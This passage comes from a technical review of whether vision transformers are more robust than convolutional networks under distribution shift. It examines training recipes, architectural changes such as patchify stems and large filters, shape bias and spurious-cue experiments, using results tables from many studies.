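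The last row comes from a separate experiment in which Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with a recipe designed for transformers. Its ImageNet-C error fell by 11.5 points, to the level of ResNet-50's, and its ordinary accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Adding dropout alone raised the ViT's ImageNet-C score from 29.9 to 40.5, an improvement nearly as large as the original gap between the ViT and ResNet-50. They found no clear effect of dropout on how well convolutional networks handled corrupted images.

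The ranking reverses when both families are trained with strong augmentation. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with all three of DeiT's augmentation methods, DeiT-S was still 6 points better on ImageNet-C and nearly 7 points better on ImageNet-A. Each study matched the recipes as closely as possible, but its result depends on which recipe the networks shared.

When Tang and colleagues pretrained both networks on ImageNet-21k, the transformer also came out ahead. ViT-B/16 rose to 50.2 on the ImageNet-C scale and 23.1% on ImageNet-A, while ResNet-50 reached 42.7 and 8.1%.

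Augmentation doesn't explain all the differences in robustness. Even with the transformer recipe, the ViT-B/16's error on ImageNet-C was about 10 points higher than DeiT-S's in the other study, although its ordinary accuracy was only 1.7 points lower. The networks differ in size, and the recipes were similar but not identical. Neither paper has an experiment that separates these possible causes.

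### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons also find that training can matter more than the choice of family. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce ImageNet objects in 14 altered forms, such as cartoons, tattoos, and scenes with heavy snow or fog, at increasing severity. They measured how much each network's error rose compared with unaltered generated images, then divided that by AlexNet's rise, so lower scores are better. Among networks of similar size with the same training data, the transformers scored 0.926 (a plain ViT) and 0.610 (DeiT3), while the convolutional networks scored 0.790 (ResNet-152) and 0.686 (ConvNeXt).

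DeiT3 is a ViT with a modern training recipe, so changing the recipe took a ViT from clearly worse than both convolutional networks to better than both. The gap between the two ViTs is about four times the gap between DeiT3 and ConvNeXt. Ordinary accuracy cannot explain DeiT3's lead over ConvNeXt, because ConvNeXt's was higher. However, their recipes differed, and the shifts are synthetic.

*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) provides a closer match in design, with two model families built on one template. ConvFormer uses convolutions throughout, while CAFormer switches to self-attention in the second half of the network. The largest CAFormer scored 48.5% on ImageNet-A, and *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) lists 40.1% for the ConvFormer of the same size. The 2026 paper also lists ordinary accuracies for two smaller pairs, where CAFormer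 leads by 0.4 and 0.6 points. If the largest pair differs by a similar amount, the steep ImageNet-A trend that Taori and colleagues measured would account for roughly 3 to 5 points of the 8.4-point gap on ImageNet-A.

Not every controlled comparison favors transformers. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained ResNet-50 and ViTs from scratch on simple artificial images, trying many settings for the ViT, then tested them on combinations of features that were missing from the training set. Both designs scored about 99.7% on familiar combinations. On unfamiliar ones, ResNet-50 won two of the three comparisons, 95.1% to 94.5% and 80.1% to 66.0%, and the ViT won the third, 71.0% to 66.0%. Images this simple are a poor guide to real photographs, but the result counts against a general advantage for transformers.

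The best recent evidence on natural shift comes from *DINOv3* (2025), in which ViTs and ConvNeXts learned from the same teacher, a ViT with 7 billion parameters trained on unlabeled web images. The table also includes ConvNeXts trained in the usual way on labeled images from the larger ImageNet collection. The ImageNet column uses the validation photographs with revised labels, and all figures are in percent.

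| Size | Network | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ConvNeXt | labels | 89.3 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| Base | ConvNeXt | ViT teacher | 89.2 | 78.2 | 61.3 |
| Base | ViT | ViT teacher | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| Large | ConvNeXt | labels | 89.6 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Large | ConvNeXt | ViT teacher | 89.4 | 82.4 | 65.2 |
| Large | ViT | ViT teacher | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |

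At the Base size, neither family led on both natural shifts. At the Large size, the ViT led by about 6 points on ImageNet-R and 10 on ObjectNet, with slightly higher ordinary accuracy. Architecture is only one possible reason for that lead, because the teacher's design may have helped the ViT students and the networks may have received images of different sizes. At both sizes, changing the training affected ImageNet-R accuracy more than changing the family did. It raised the ConvNeXts' accuracy there by 21 and 24 points, while their ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same. The ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S in 2021 gained less than a point on ImageNet-A, but its teacher was a small network trained only on ImageNet.

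## Is self-attention the cause, or another part of the design?

Matching the training recipe cannot show which part of a transformer makes it robust, because a transformer differs from a ResNet in its first layer, normalization and activations as well as in its attention. Bai and colleagues' hybrid and distillation experiments treated the transformer block as a unit. Bai and Xie later co-wrote *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang et al., 2022), which reached the opposite conclusion. In that study, ResNets with several parts of the transformer's design but no attention beat DeiT-S on four shifted test sets.

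### The starting networks

At DeiT-S's scale, Wang and colleagues trained every network with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept compute close to DeiT-S's 4.6 billion operations per image. They started from a ResNet-50 whose 3×3 convolutions they had replaced with depth-wise ones, in which each filter processes a single channel. This change reduces the weights in a k×k layer with C input and C output channels from k²C² to k²C. They used the saved computation to add more channels.

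This gave four networks. ResNet-DW keeps the usual block, which narrows the channels before the 3×3 layer and widens them afterwards. The other three use an inverted block, which widens the channels and then narrows them. The depth-wise layer comes in the middle of the block in ResNet-Inverted-DW, at the start in ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW and at the end in ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW.

These are some of their results before any further change, in percent, with two larger networks for comparison:

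| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 39.2 | 27.7 | 9.9 | 51.2 |
| ResNet-DW | 79.7 | 41.3 | 29.1 | 10.6 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | 80.0 | 41.9 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 79.7 | 42.9 | 30.8 | 12.9 | 47.9 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 42.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 81.7 | 45.1 | 34.5 | 13.8 | 42.2 |
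| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 44.7 | 32.0 | 19.6 | 37.9 |

The last column seems to contain plain error rates, not mCE. The same paper lists 41.6 for the smallest ConvNeXt, but *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* gives that model's mCE as 53.2.

Wang and colleagues describe their starting networks as "significantly less robust" than DeiT-S, but that is true only on the two synthetic tests, where the transformers led by 5 to 6 points on Stylized-ImageNet and 4 to 5 on ImageNet-C. On the natural ones, ResNet-Inverted-DW equaled DeiT-S on ImageNet-R and was slightly ahead on ImageNet-Sketch, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. ResNet-200 slightly beat DeiT-B on ImageNet-R and beat it by 2.5 points on ImageNet-Sketch. So on these two natural shifts, there was no transformer advantage for self-attention to explain once the convolutional network was as accurate as the transformer.

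### Larger patches

Wang and colleagues first replaced the ResNet's stem. The usual stem, a 7×7 convolution followed by pooling, shrinks the image by a factor of four in each direction. Their "patchify" stem instead splits the image into patches of 4×4, 8×8 or 16×16 pixels. For the larger patches, they added blocks later in the network to keep compute similar.

With 16×16 patches, all four networks improved on all four shifted tests, but their ordinary accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points. ResNet-DW, for example, rose from 41.3% to 44.8% on ImageNet-R and from 10.6% to 17.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, but dropped from 79.7% to 78.5% on ImageNet. Higher ordinary accuracy therefore cannot explain the gains. Patches of 8×8 pixels added 1 to 2 points on ImageNet-R with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Patches of 4×4 pixels, the size ConvNeXt uses, slightly lowered ImageNet-R accuracy in every network.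 Cutting the image into separate patches therefore does not help unless the patches are large.

Large patches may help by averaging out noise. If a filter averages k×k pixels, each with independent noise of variance σ², the noise in its output has variance

σ² / k²

A 16×16 average therefore leaves about a fifth as much noise as a 7×7 average. Learned filters are not plain averages, but *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) proved that noise falls at least this fast, up to a constant, for a broader class of smoothing filters. It also found that, among ResNet-50s trained on five smaller datasets, those with larger first-layer filters classified noisy images more accurately.

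The evidence from pretrained ViTs is weaker. Kim and colleagues ranked 1,174 models by accuracy before and after adding noise, and ViT-B/32 climbed further in the ranking than ViT-B/16. But the two models lost almost the same amount of accuracy, 16.5 and 16.9 points. The theory is also about noise, not changes of style, so it does not explain why large patches help with drawings.

Patches also make the network work on a coarser grid. After 16×16 patches the grid has 14×14 positions, and a 3×3 filter spans 48 pixels of the image instead of about 12. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments helps separate this effect from that of the patches themselves. They built a stem from four overlapping 3×3 layers, each of which halves the image's width and height, so it shrinks the image as much as 16×16 patches do. These are the results for ResNet-Inverted-DW, in percent:

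| Stem | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual ResNet stem | 80.0 | 41.9 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 47.7 |
| four 3×3 layers | 79.9 | 43.2 | 31.2 | 16.9 | 46.2 |
| 16×16 patches | 78.1 | 44.7 | 32.4 | 17.4 | 42.9 |

The overlapping layers gave most of the improvement on stylized images, about half of it on the two natural tests, and less than a third of it on ImageNet-C. They also avoided the loss of ordinary accuracy. A coarser grid therefore seems to explain the result on stylized images, while the patches themselves matter more for corruptions.

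### Larger filters

Larger filters let a convolutional network combine information from a wider area of the image, which is part of what self-attention does. Enlarging ResNet-50's filters from 3×3 to 5×5 would raise compute from 4.1 to 7.4 billion operations, but with depth-wise filters, going from 3×3 to 13×13 usually adds only 0.3 billion. Wang and colleagues found that larger filters generally improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, with little further gain at the largest sizes.

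It is less clear that large filters improve robustness beyond what higher ImageNet accuracy would bring. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, trained the smallest ConvNeXt for 120 epochs with filters of five sizes. With 51×51 filters instead of 3×3, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 81.6% on ImageNet, from 28.9% to 31.8% on ImageNet-R, and from 5.2% to 10.7% on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R accuracy therefore rose about 1.3 points for each point gained on ImageNet, compared with 1.8 points between ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 in the first table above.

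Chen and colleagues also trained a version of RepLKNet, a convolutional network with 31×31 filters, using 3×3 filters instead. The smaller filters reduced its accuracy from 43.9% to 32.9% on ImageNet-R and from 29.4% to 14.6% on ImageNet-A. The researchers concluded that filter size is the key to robustness. But this comparison doesn't correct for ordinary accuracy, which smaller filters also reduced in the ConvNeXt experiment.

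### Fewer activation and normalization layers

A ResNet block has three convolutional layers, each with its own normalization and activation. A transformer block has fewer of both. Wang and colleagues followed ConvNeXt and kept only one of each.

ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW reached 80.1% on ImageNet with the remaining activation after the layer that widens the channels, but only 67.8% or 68.7% with it elsewhere. This is expected because, without an activation between them, the widening and narrowing layers amount to a single linear map, so the extra channels add nothing.

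The reason fewer of these layers should help under shift is less clear. One possible reason is that batch normalization rescales test images using statistics from the training images, and those statistics may not fit unfamiliar images well. Another is that ReLU discards negative values. Wang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

The following table averages the effects over their four networks, in percentage points. A negative number in the last column means fewer errors.

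| Change | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patches | −1.7 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +5.3 | −5.1 |
| one normalization and one activation | +0.5 | +3.4 | +2.5 | +1.5 | −1.8 |
| larger filters, one normalization and one activation | +1.2 | +3.9 | +2.7 | +2.5 | −4.1 |
| all three changes | −0.4 | +4.5 | +3.8 | +7.8 | −7.0 |

Large patches helped most on the synthetic tests, and removing layers helped most on the natural ones. With larger filters and fewer layers but no patches, all four networks beat DeiT-S by at least 2 points on ImageNet-R and 1.7 points on ImageNet-Sketch, but trailed it on both synthetic tests. In these experiments, the networks needed patches only to match the transformer on synthetic shift.

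The source probably contains a copying error, because two rows of results for ResNet-Inverted-DW with fewer layers are repeated exactly under ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW. Leaving out the first network changes each average in the second row by at most 0.4 points.

### The combined network

Wang and colleagues call the networks with all three changes Robust-ResNets. Robust-ResNet-DW has 16×16 patches and 11×11 filters, and its results against DeiT-S were as follows, in percent:

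| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-ResNet-DW | 79.4 | 45.9 | 33.0 | 18.6 | 42.3 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 42.8 |

The other three Robust-ResNets also beat DeiT-S on all four shifted tests. Robust-ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW did best of the three on natural shift, with 48.7% on ImageNet-R and 35.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. Wang and colleagues trained each network three times, and the standard deviations were at most 0.6 points on any test and at most 0.3 on the two natural ones. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 4-point leads on the natural tests, though it could explain the half-point lead on ImageNet-C.

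The changes overlap, so their effects do not simply add up. For example, ResNet-Inverted-DW did better on every test with only two of the changes, patches and larger filters, than with all three. It is also the only network that kept 7×7 filters, because training with larger ones could be unstable.

Wang and colleagues chose the patch size and the positions of the remaining layers after seeing results on the same shifted tests, and they did not search for a better transformer. Both choices favor the convolutional networks, although the recipe, which others had designed for DeiT, favors the transformer. Even so, a network without attention can match or beat DeiT-S on these tests, so attention is not necessary for that level of robustness. Attention may still have an effect, since a transformer with the same improvements might do better.

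Wang and colleagues also repeated Bai and colleagues' distillation experiment, with DeiT-S as the teacher. Distillation changed the students' ImageNet-R scores only slightly, from 45.9% to 46.5% for Robust-ResNet-DW and from 41.3% to 40.9% for ResNet-DW. Robust-ResNet-DW outscored DeiT-S both with and without distillation.

When scaled up to DeiT-B's compute, the best Robust-ResNet scored 50.5% on ImageNet-R and 37.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with DeiT-B's 44.7% and 32.0%, at almost the same ordinary accuracy. However, the larger Robust-ResNets used ConvNeXt's training recipe, so architecture is not the only difference. The weakest of them, Robust-ResNet-DW-B, did slightly worse than DeiT-B on both synthetic tests and slightly worse than the plain ResNet-200 on ImageNet-Sketch.

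The study did not include ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, and it reports ImageNet-A results only in an appendix. There, DeiT-S scored 19.9%, the Robust-ResNets 11.8% to 14.0%, and ResNet-50 7.0%. With test images 320 pixels wide instead of 224, DeiT-S scored 23.6% and the Robust-ResNets 19.0% to 22.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than usual, which would explain why larger images help. The filtering against ResNet-50 may also lower the scores of networks derived from it, but we cannot tell from these results whether DeiT-S's lead reflects that penalty or a real benefit of attention.

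### Replacing only the attention layers

A more direct test of attention is to keep the rest of the network and change only how it mixes information between positions. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* does this by comparing ConvFormer, which is convolutional, with CAFormer, which uses self-attention in its later layers. CAFormer-S36 and the larger ConvFormer-M36 have the same ordinary accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone, and almost the same after fine-tuning on larger images.

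| Image width | Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | ConvFormer-M36 | 84.5 | 37.6 | 51.0 | 39.2 | 46.5 |
| 224 | CAFormer-S36 | 84.5 | 40.9 | 51.7 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| 384 | ConvFormer-M36 | 85.6 | 53.5 | 52.2 | 38.5 | 48.4 |
| 384 | CAFormer-S36 | 85.7 | 57.1 | 54.5 | 41.7 | 42.7 |

At 224 pixels, attention made little difference on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. At 384 pixels, the network with attention led by 2 to 3 points on both. The gap may have grown because a filter of fixed size covers a smaller share of a larger image, while attention still covers all of it. On ImageNet-A, the lead was over 3 points at both sizes. The two networks were trained with different optimizers, so attention may not be the only cause, but this comparison is some of the best evidence that attention has an effect.

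Besides convolution, another alternative to attention is Mamba, which passes information along the sequence of patches through a running summary that it updates at each step. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RNN as Linear Transformer*, used DINO to train both a ViT-B and a Mamba network of similar size on ImageNet without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to the outputs. Ordinary accuracy was almost equal, at 78.2% for the ViT and 78.1% for Mamba, and both scored 66.6% on ImageNetV2. Mamba led on ImageNet-Sketch, 27.6% to 25.5%, while the ViT led on ImageNet-A, 15.4% to 14.2%, and on ImageNet-R, 38.0% to 33.1%.

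Yang and colleagues relate the ViT's better results to the higher rank of its attention matrix, which allows more varied mixing. That explanation doesn't fit the result on ImageNet-Sketch. A third network, which used linear attention (a simplified form), did worst on every test, but its ordinary accuracy was also 3.5 points lower.

The form of attention may matter too. Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Attention Matters*, tested five versions in small ViTs on images with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on clear images scored between 61.5% and 68.0%, and the standard version scored 67.0%.

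### Changing where a transformer attends

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, kept self-attention and changed what the network attends to. The experiments used ViT-S on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The first step was to pretrain a teacher to fill in hidden parts of images. Ponnock then trained students in three ways, three times each:

1. Some started from random weights and learned from labels alone.
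2. Some started from the teacher's weights and fine-tuned all of them.
3. Some started from random weights and learned from the labels while also copying the teacher's attention weights, but not the features it computes.

If a network's robustness comes from its attention patterns, the students that copied those patterns should be as robust as the fine-tuned ones. Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy under shift divided by ordinary accuracy on the same classes, averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2. The paper calls this effective robustness, but Taori and colleagues use that term for a different measure, the distance from a trend line. Before training, Ponnock set 0.01 as the smallest gap that would count.

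| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| labels alone | 84.6–85.0% | 0.417–0.420 |
| copied attention, stopped early | 82.5–88.0% | 0.437–0.478 |
| copied attention, full 300 epochs | 87.9–88.5% | 0.485–0.490 |
| fine-tuned | 89.0–89.3% | 0.491–0.496 |

The copying worked almost perfectly, but these students trailed the fine-tuned ones by 0.018 to 0.058 when a rule stopped training once ordinary accuracy leveled off. With the full 300 epochs, the gap fell below 0.01 in two of the three runs and was 0.011 in the third. The attention patterns barely changed during the extra training, so other parts of the network must have improved. Measured as distance from a trend line fitted to all the models, the early gap reversed in two of the three runs.

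Ponnock then altered the copied patterns directly by penalizing different patches for attending to the same places. The strongest penalty changed this overlap by half as much as it differed between the copying and fine-tuned students. Ponnock had predicted that robustness would improve, but at matched accuracy the average change was within one percentage point at all four penalty strengths. With only three runs per strength, the uncertainty was at least 2.6 points either way, so a moderate effect remains possible.

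Ponnock concludes that the early gap probably came from the students' features, not their visible attention patterns. The experiment changed only one property of those patterns, and in only one direction. It also included no convolutional networks, so it did not test whether attention gives transformers an advantage over them.

The students trained on labels alone are evidence that attention patterns do matter. They had the same architecture, images and 300-epoch schedule as the students that copied attention, yet their robustness ratio was about 0.07 lower. Ordinary accuracy explains only part of this, because even the copying student that stopped at 82.5% had a higher ratio than any student trained on labels alone. It did better than those students on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, about the same on ImageNetV2, and worse on ImageNet-A.

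## Do transformers rely on different visual cues?

A popular explanation for transformers' robustness is that they use different visual cues from CNNs. On this account, a CNN recognizes a cat mainly by its fur and by the places where cats usually appear, while a transformer relies on the animal's outline and the arrangement of its parts. Drawings and unfamiliar settings change texture and background but leave shape mostly intact, so a network that relies on shape should lose less accuracy.

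*In Transformer We Trust?*, Mondal and Jagtap's survey from February 2026, still attributes transformers' robustness to natural variation largely to "the shape bias of self-attention". Its evidence is Paul and Chen's accuracy scores, including the doubtful 4.3-fold lead on ImageNet-A, but accuracy scores don't show which cues a network used. The survey also notes that adversarial images made for CNNs often fail to fool transformers. That suggests the two families use different features, but not that transformers rely more on shape and CNNs more on texture.

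The explanation holds only if transformers rely on shape more than comparable CNNs do and relying on shape improves accuracy under natural shift. Researchers have tested both claims.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues introduced the usual test along with Stylized-ImageNet. Style transfer gives an object of one class the texture of another, producing, for example, a bear with the surface of a clock. The test set has 1,280 such images in 16 broad classes, made from 160 pictures that supply shapes and 48 that supply textures. If a network names the shape's class for n_s images and the texture's class for n_t, then

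shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

The score excludes answers that match neither class. According to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024), people score about 0.96 and most networks score far lower.

Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT-S had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50 after both trained on ordinary ImageNet images. But the two models had different training recipes, and training can change shape bias greatly. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, DeiT-S had a shape bias of 0.93 but classified ordinary photographs poorly. Another DeiT-S, which learned about shape from a ResNet-50 teacher trained on stylized images, classified 75.3% of ordinary photographs correctly but had a shape bias of only 0.39.

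Pinto and colleagues ran the test on networks with ImageNet-21k pretraining and found no consistent difference between the families. They reported accuracy, the share of all images that a network assigned to the shape's class, rather than shape-bias ratios. ViT-L/16 did best by a wide margin, with 47.19%. Size alone doesn't explain its lead, since the slightly larger ConvNeXt-XL scored 36.95%. But ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B differed by only two images, at 30.78% and 30.63%. Swin-B scored 26.95% and Swin-L 30.08%, both lower than every convolutional network in the comparison, so self-attention is not enough to make a network favor shape.

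Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, found a clearer difference. They compared ConvNeXt with DeiT3, the ViT with a modern recipe, at nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (85.5% for both Base models). They also compared the two designs after CLIP training, which uses captioned web images instead of class labels. These are the shape biases, in percent:

| Training | Network | Base | Large | Huge |
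|---|---|---|---|---|
| labels | ViT | 39.8 | 51.3 | 57.1 |
| labels | ConvNeXt | 33.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| CLIP | ViT | 46.4 | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| CLIP | ConvNeXt | 45.9 | 56.9 | 67.0 |

Among networks trained on labels, the ViT had a higher shape bias than the ConvNeXt at every size, but among those trained on captions, the Base models were almost equal and the larger ConvNeXts had a higher shape bias than the larger ViTs. The network with the highest shape bias in the table is convolutional, although Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that convolutions may favor texture because they work locally. The ViT's lead among the label-trained networks may also come partly from its training recipe, and the Huge ViT has nearly twice as many parameters as the Huge ConvNeXt.

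It is also unclear how well the test measures a preference for shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the images show one cue much more clearly than the other. In one, an elephant's texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognizable. When they asked people to identify the textures, agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because shape bias is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how well a network recognizes either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

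Measured shape bias also depends on which classes count as possible predictions. Researchers usually restrict predictions to a short list of classes. With that restriction, CNNs trained on ImageNet identified on average 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures. When any ImageNet class was allowed, the figures fell to 4% and 21%. Shape bias calculated from these averages would be 40% with the short list and 16% with all classes, a larger difference than any between a ViT and a ConvNeXt in the table above.

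### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, so the network gets more evidence of texture than of shape. They removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 classes and measured how much accuracy remained, rather than putting conflicting cues in the same image.

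They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3×3 grid breaks up an object's overall outline, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up the shapes of its parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Viewer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
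|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.938 | 0.606 | 0.910 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 |
| DeiT | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 |
| Swin | 0.924 | 0.713 | 0.906 |

With the basic training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when smoothing removed fine texture, but only 28% when the 6×6 shuffle broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture. With the modern recipe, from "ResNet strikes back", ResNet-50 came close to the ViT on both shuffles but still lost more accuracy from smoothing. DeiT and Swin did better than the convolutional networks on the 6×6 shuffle, but they have about three times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt.

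These results fit poorly with the idea that transformers are robust because they rely on shape. If they relied on shape more than CNNs do, breaking up shapes should hurt them more, but in the 6×6 test it hurt them less. This may be because random erasing and CutMix, both common in modern training recipes, prepare a network for shuffled image pieces. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such augmentation could affect their results.

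Transformers can use shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether the internal representations of recent ViTs distinguish objects from their backgrounds. In several models, randomizing textures did not reduce performance. This shows that shape was sufficient for the task, but not that transformers depend on shape more than CNNs do when classifying photographs.

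### Simple and complex cues

Texture is only one example of an easy cue that a network might use in place of a more reliable one. Pinto and colleagues tested whether transformers avoid easy cues in general, using an experiment that others had designed for CNNs:

1. They joined two small pictures into one image. One half was a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, and the other was a photograph from CIFAR-10, which is visually more complex.
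2. In the training images, the two halves always went together. For example, a 0 appeared with a car and had the label +1, while a 1 appeared with a truck and had the label −1. A network could learn the task from either half or from both.
3. They fine-tuned 13 networks on these images for three epochs. All of them reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same pairings.
4. They randomized the digits in the test images and measured accuracy. They then restored the digits and randomized the photographs instead.

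With random digits, 12 of the 13 networks scored between 48.1% and 48.8%, about as well as guessing. With random photographs, the same networks scored at least 99.6%. Both the transformers and the CNNs among them had learned the digits and ignored the photographs. The exception, ViT-L/16, scored 52.79% with random digits and 95.66% with random photographs, so the photographs had a small influence on its answers.

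Pinto and colleagues also mapped the attention weights of ViT-B/16. The weights had no clear focus in the first layer but increased around the digit in later layers. Self-attention gave the network access to the whole image, but training concentrated its attention on the digit, which was the easier half.

The experiment has limits. The digit alone was enough to solve the task, so learning the photograph as well would not have helped the networks. Nearly all the scores are also close to 50% or 100%, so the test could miss a moderate difference between the families.

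### Backgrounds and misleading clues

Backgrounds are a more realistic easy cue, and the early studies disagreed about whether transformers rely on them less. When Pinto and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-9 test, the accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 3.53 points for ConvNeXt-B, 4.34 for ViT-B/16 and 4.47 for Swin-B. Differences of less than a point between single networks could be chance, but all three ConvNeXts had smaller gaps (2.9 to 3.6 points) than all four transformers (4.0 to 4.5). The BiT networks, which are older CNNs, had gaps of 4.5 to 7.0 points, so a comparison with older CNNs alone would have favored the transformers.

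ImageNet-9 tests classifiers that are already trained, whereas Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned networks on data with a misleading visual cue. They used Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The main score is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, which should be poor for a network that relies on backgrounds.

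| Pretraining | Transformer | Worst-group accuracy | CNN | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | BiT R50x3 | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-S/16 | 85.5% | BiT R50x1 | 75.1% |
| ImageNet only | DeiT-B | 44.6% | BiT R50x3 | 60.3% |
| ImageNet only | DeiT-S | 46.7% | BiT R50x1 | 63.5% |

The transformers led by 9 to 10 points after pretraining on ImageNet-21k and trailed by 16 to 17 after pretraining on ImageNet alone. DeiT has the same architecture as ViT, so the larger dataset probably explains most of the change, although the augmentation also differed. After pretraining on the larger dataset, ViT-B/16 also scored 94.1% on celebrity photographs in which gender was a misleading clue to hair color, while BiT R50x3 scored 89.8%.

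The transformer's lead is much smaller on a second Waterbirds measure. Ghosal and colleagues placed each bird on both kinds of background and counted how often a correct prediction stayed the same. ViT-B/16 was consistent for 93.9% of pairs and BiT R50x3 for 92.9%.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the pretrained ViTs succeeded because they learned better from the few training images where the clue is misleading. When they removed 90% of the training images of waterbirds on land, BiT's worst-group accuracy fell almost to chance, while the ViT's fell less.

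They also credit global attention. When they restricted each patch of a fine-tuned ViT to attending only to nearby patches, worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the limit tightened. However, they imposed the limit only during testing, on a network that had learned to use unrestricted attention, so the drop may reflect the change itself. A ViT trained with local attention from the start might have done better. Global attention can't be enough on its own, because the DeiTs had it and did worse than the CNNs.

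The families also differ in how well they handle changes in an object's position. For *SI-SCORE*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) pasted objects at different positions on plain backgrounds. ViTs kept more of their accuracy near the edges of the image than BiTs with similar ImageNet accuracy. Yung and colleagues suggest the cause may be the zeros that BiT's convolutions add around the border. The ViTs' advantage near the edges could contribute to their lead over BiT on ImageNet-A, where many objects are off-center, but the study did not test that.

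### Does shape bias predict accuracy under natural shift?

Even if transformers favor shape, that preference may not make them robust. Gavrikov and Keuper tested the connection using 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, all without extra data. Networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary images. On ImageNet-A, only networks with a strong texture bias improved significantly, but texture bias didn't guarantee a good result. The most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 0.13, scored 10.4 points below the best network, whose shape bias was 0.17.

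On the other shifted tests, the relationship often differed between networks trained to resist adversarial attacks and other networks. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that shape bias cannot predict how well a network generalizes overall. When they held the architecture constant, many correlations from earlier studies disappeared, so those correlations may have come from other design differences rather than shape bias. Their evidence on drawings is less direct, because they averaged results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch with those on the synthetic Stylized-ImageNet.

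*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) gives the shape explanation more support. Across 86 models, shape bias correlated with robustness to noise (r = 0.62). A different measure, intended to capture how well a model processes an object's shape as a whole, correlated more strongly (r = 0.81). The cue-conflict test may therefore underestimate the importance of shape. But the noise was synthetic, and other differences between the models could explain the correlations.

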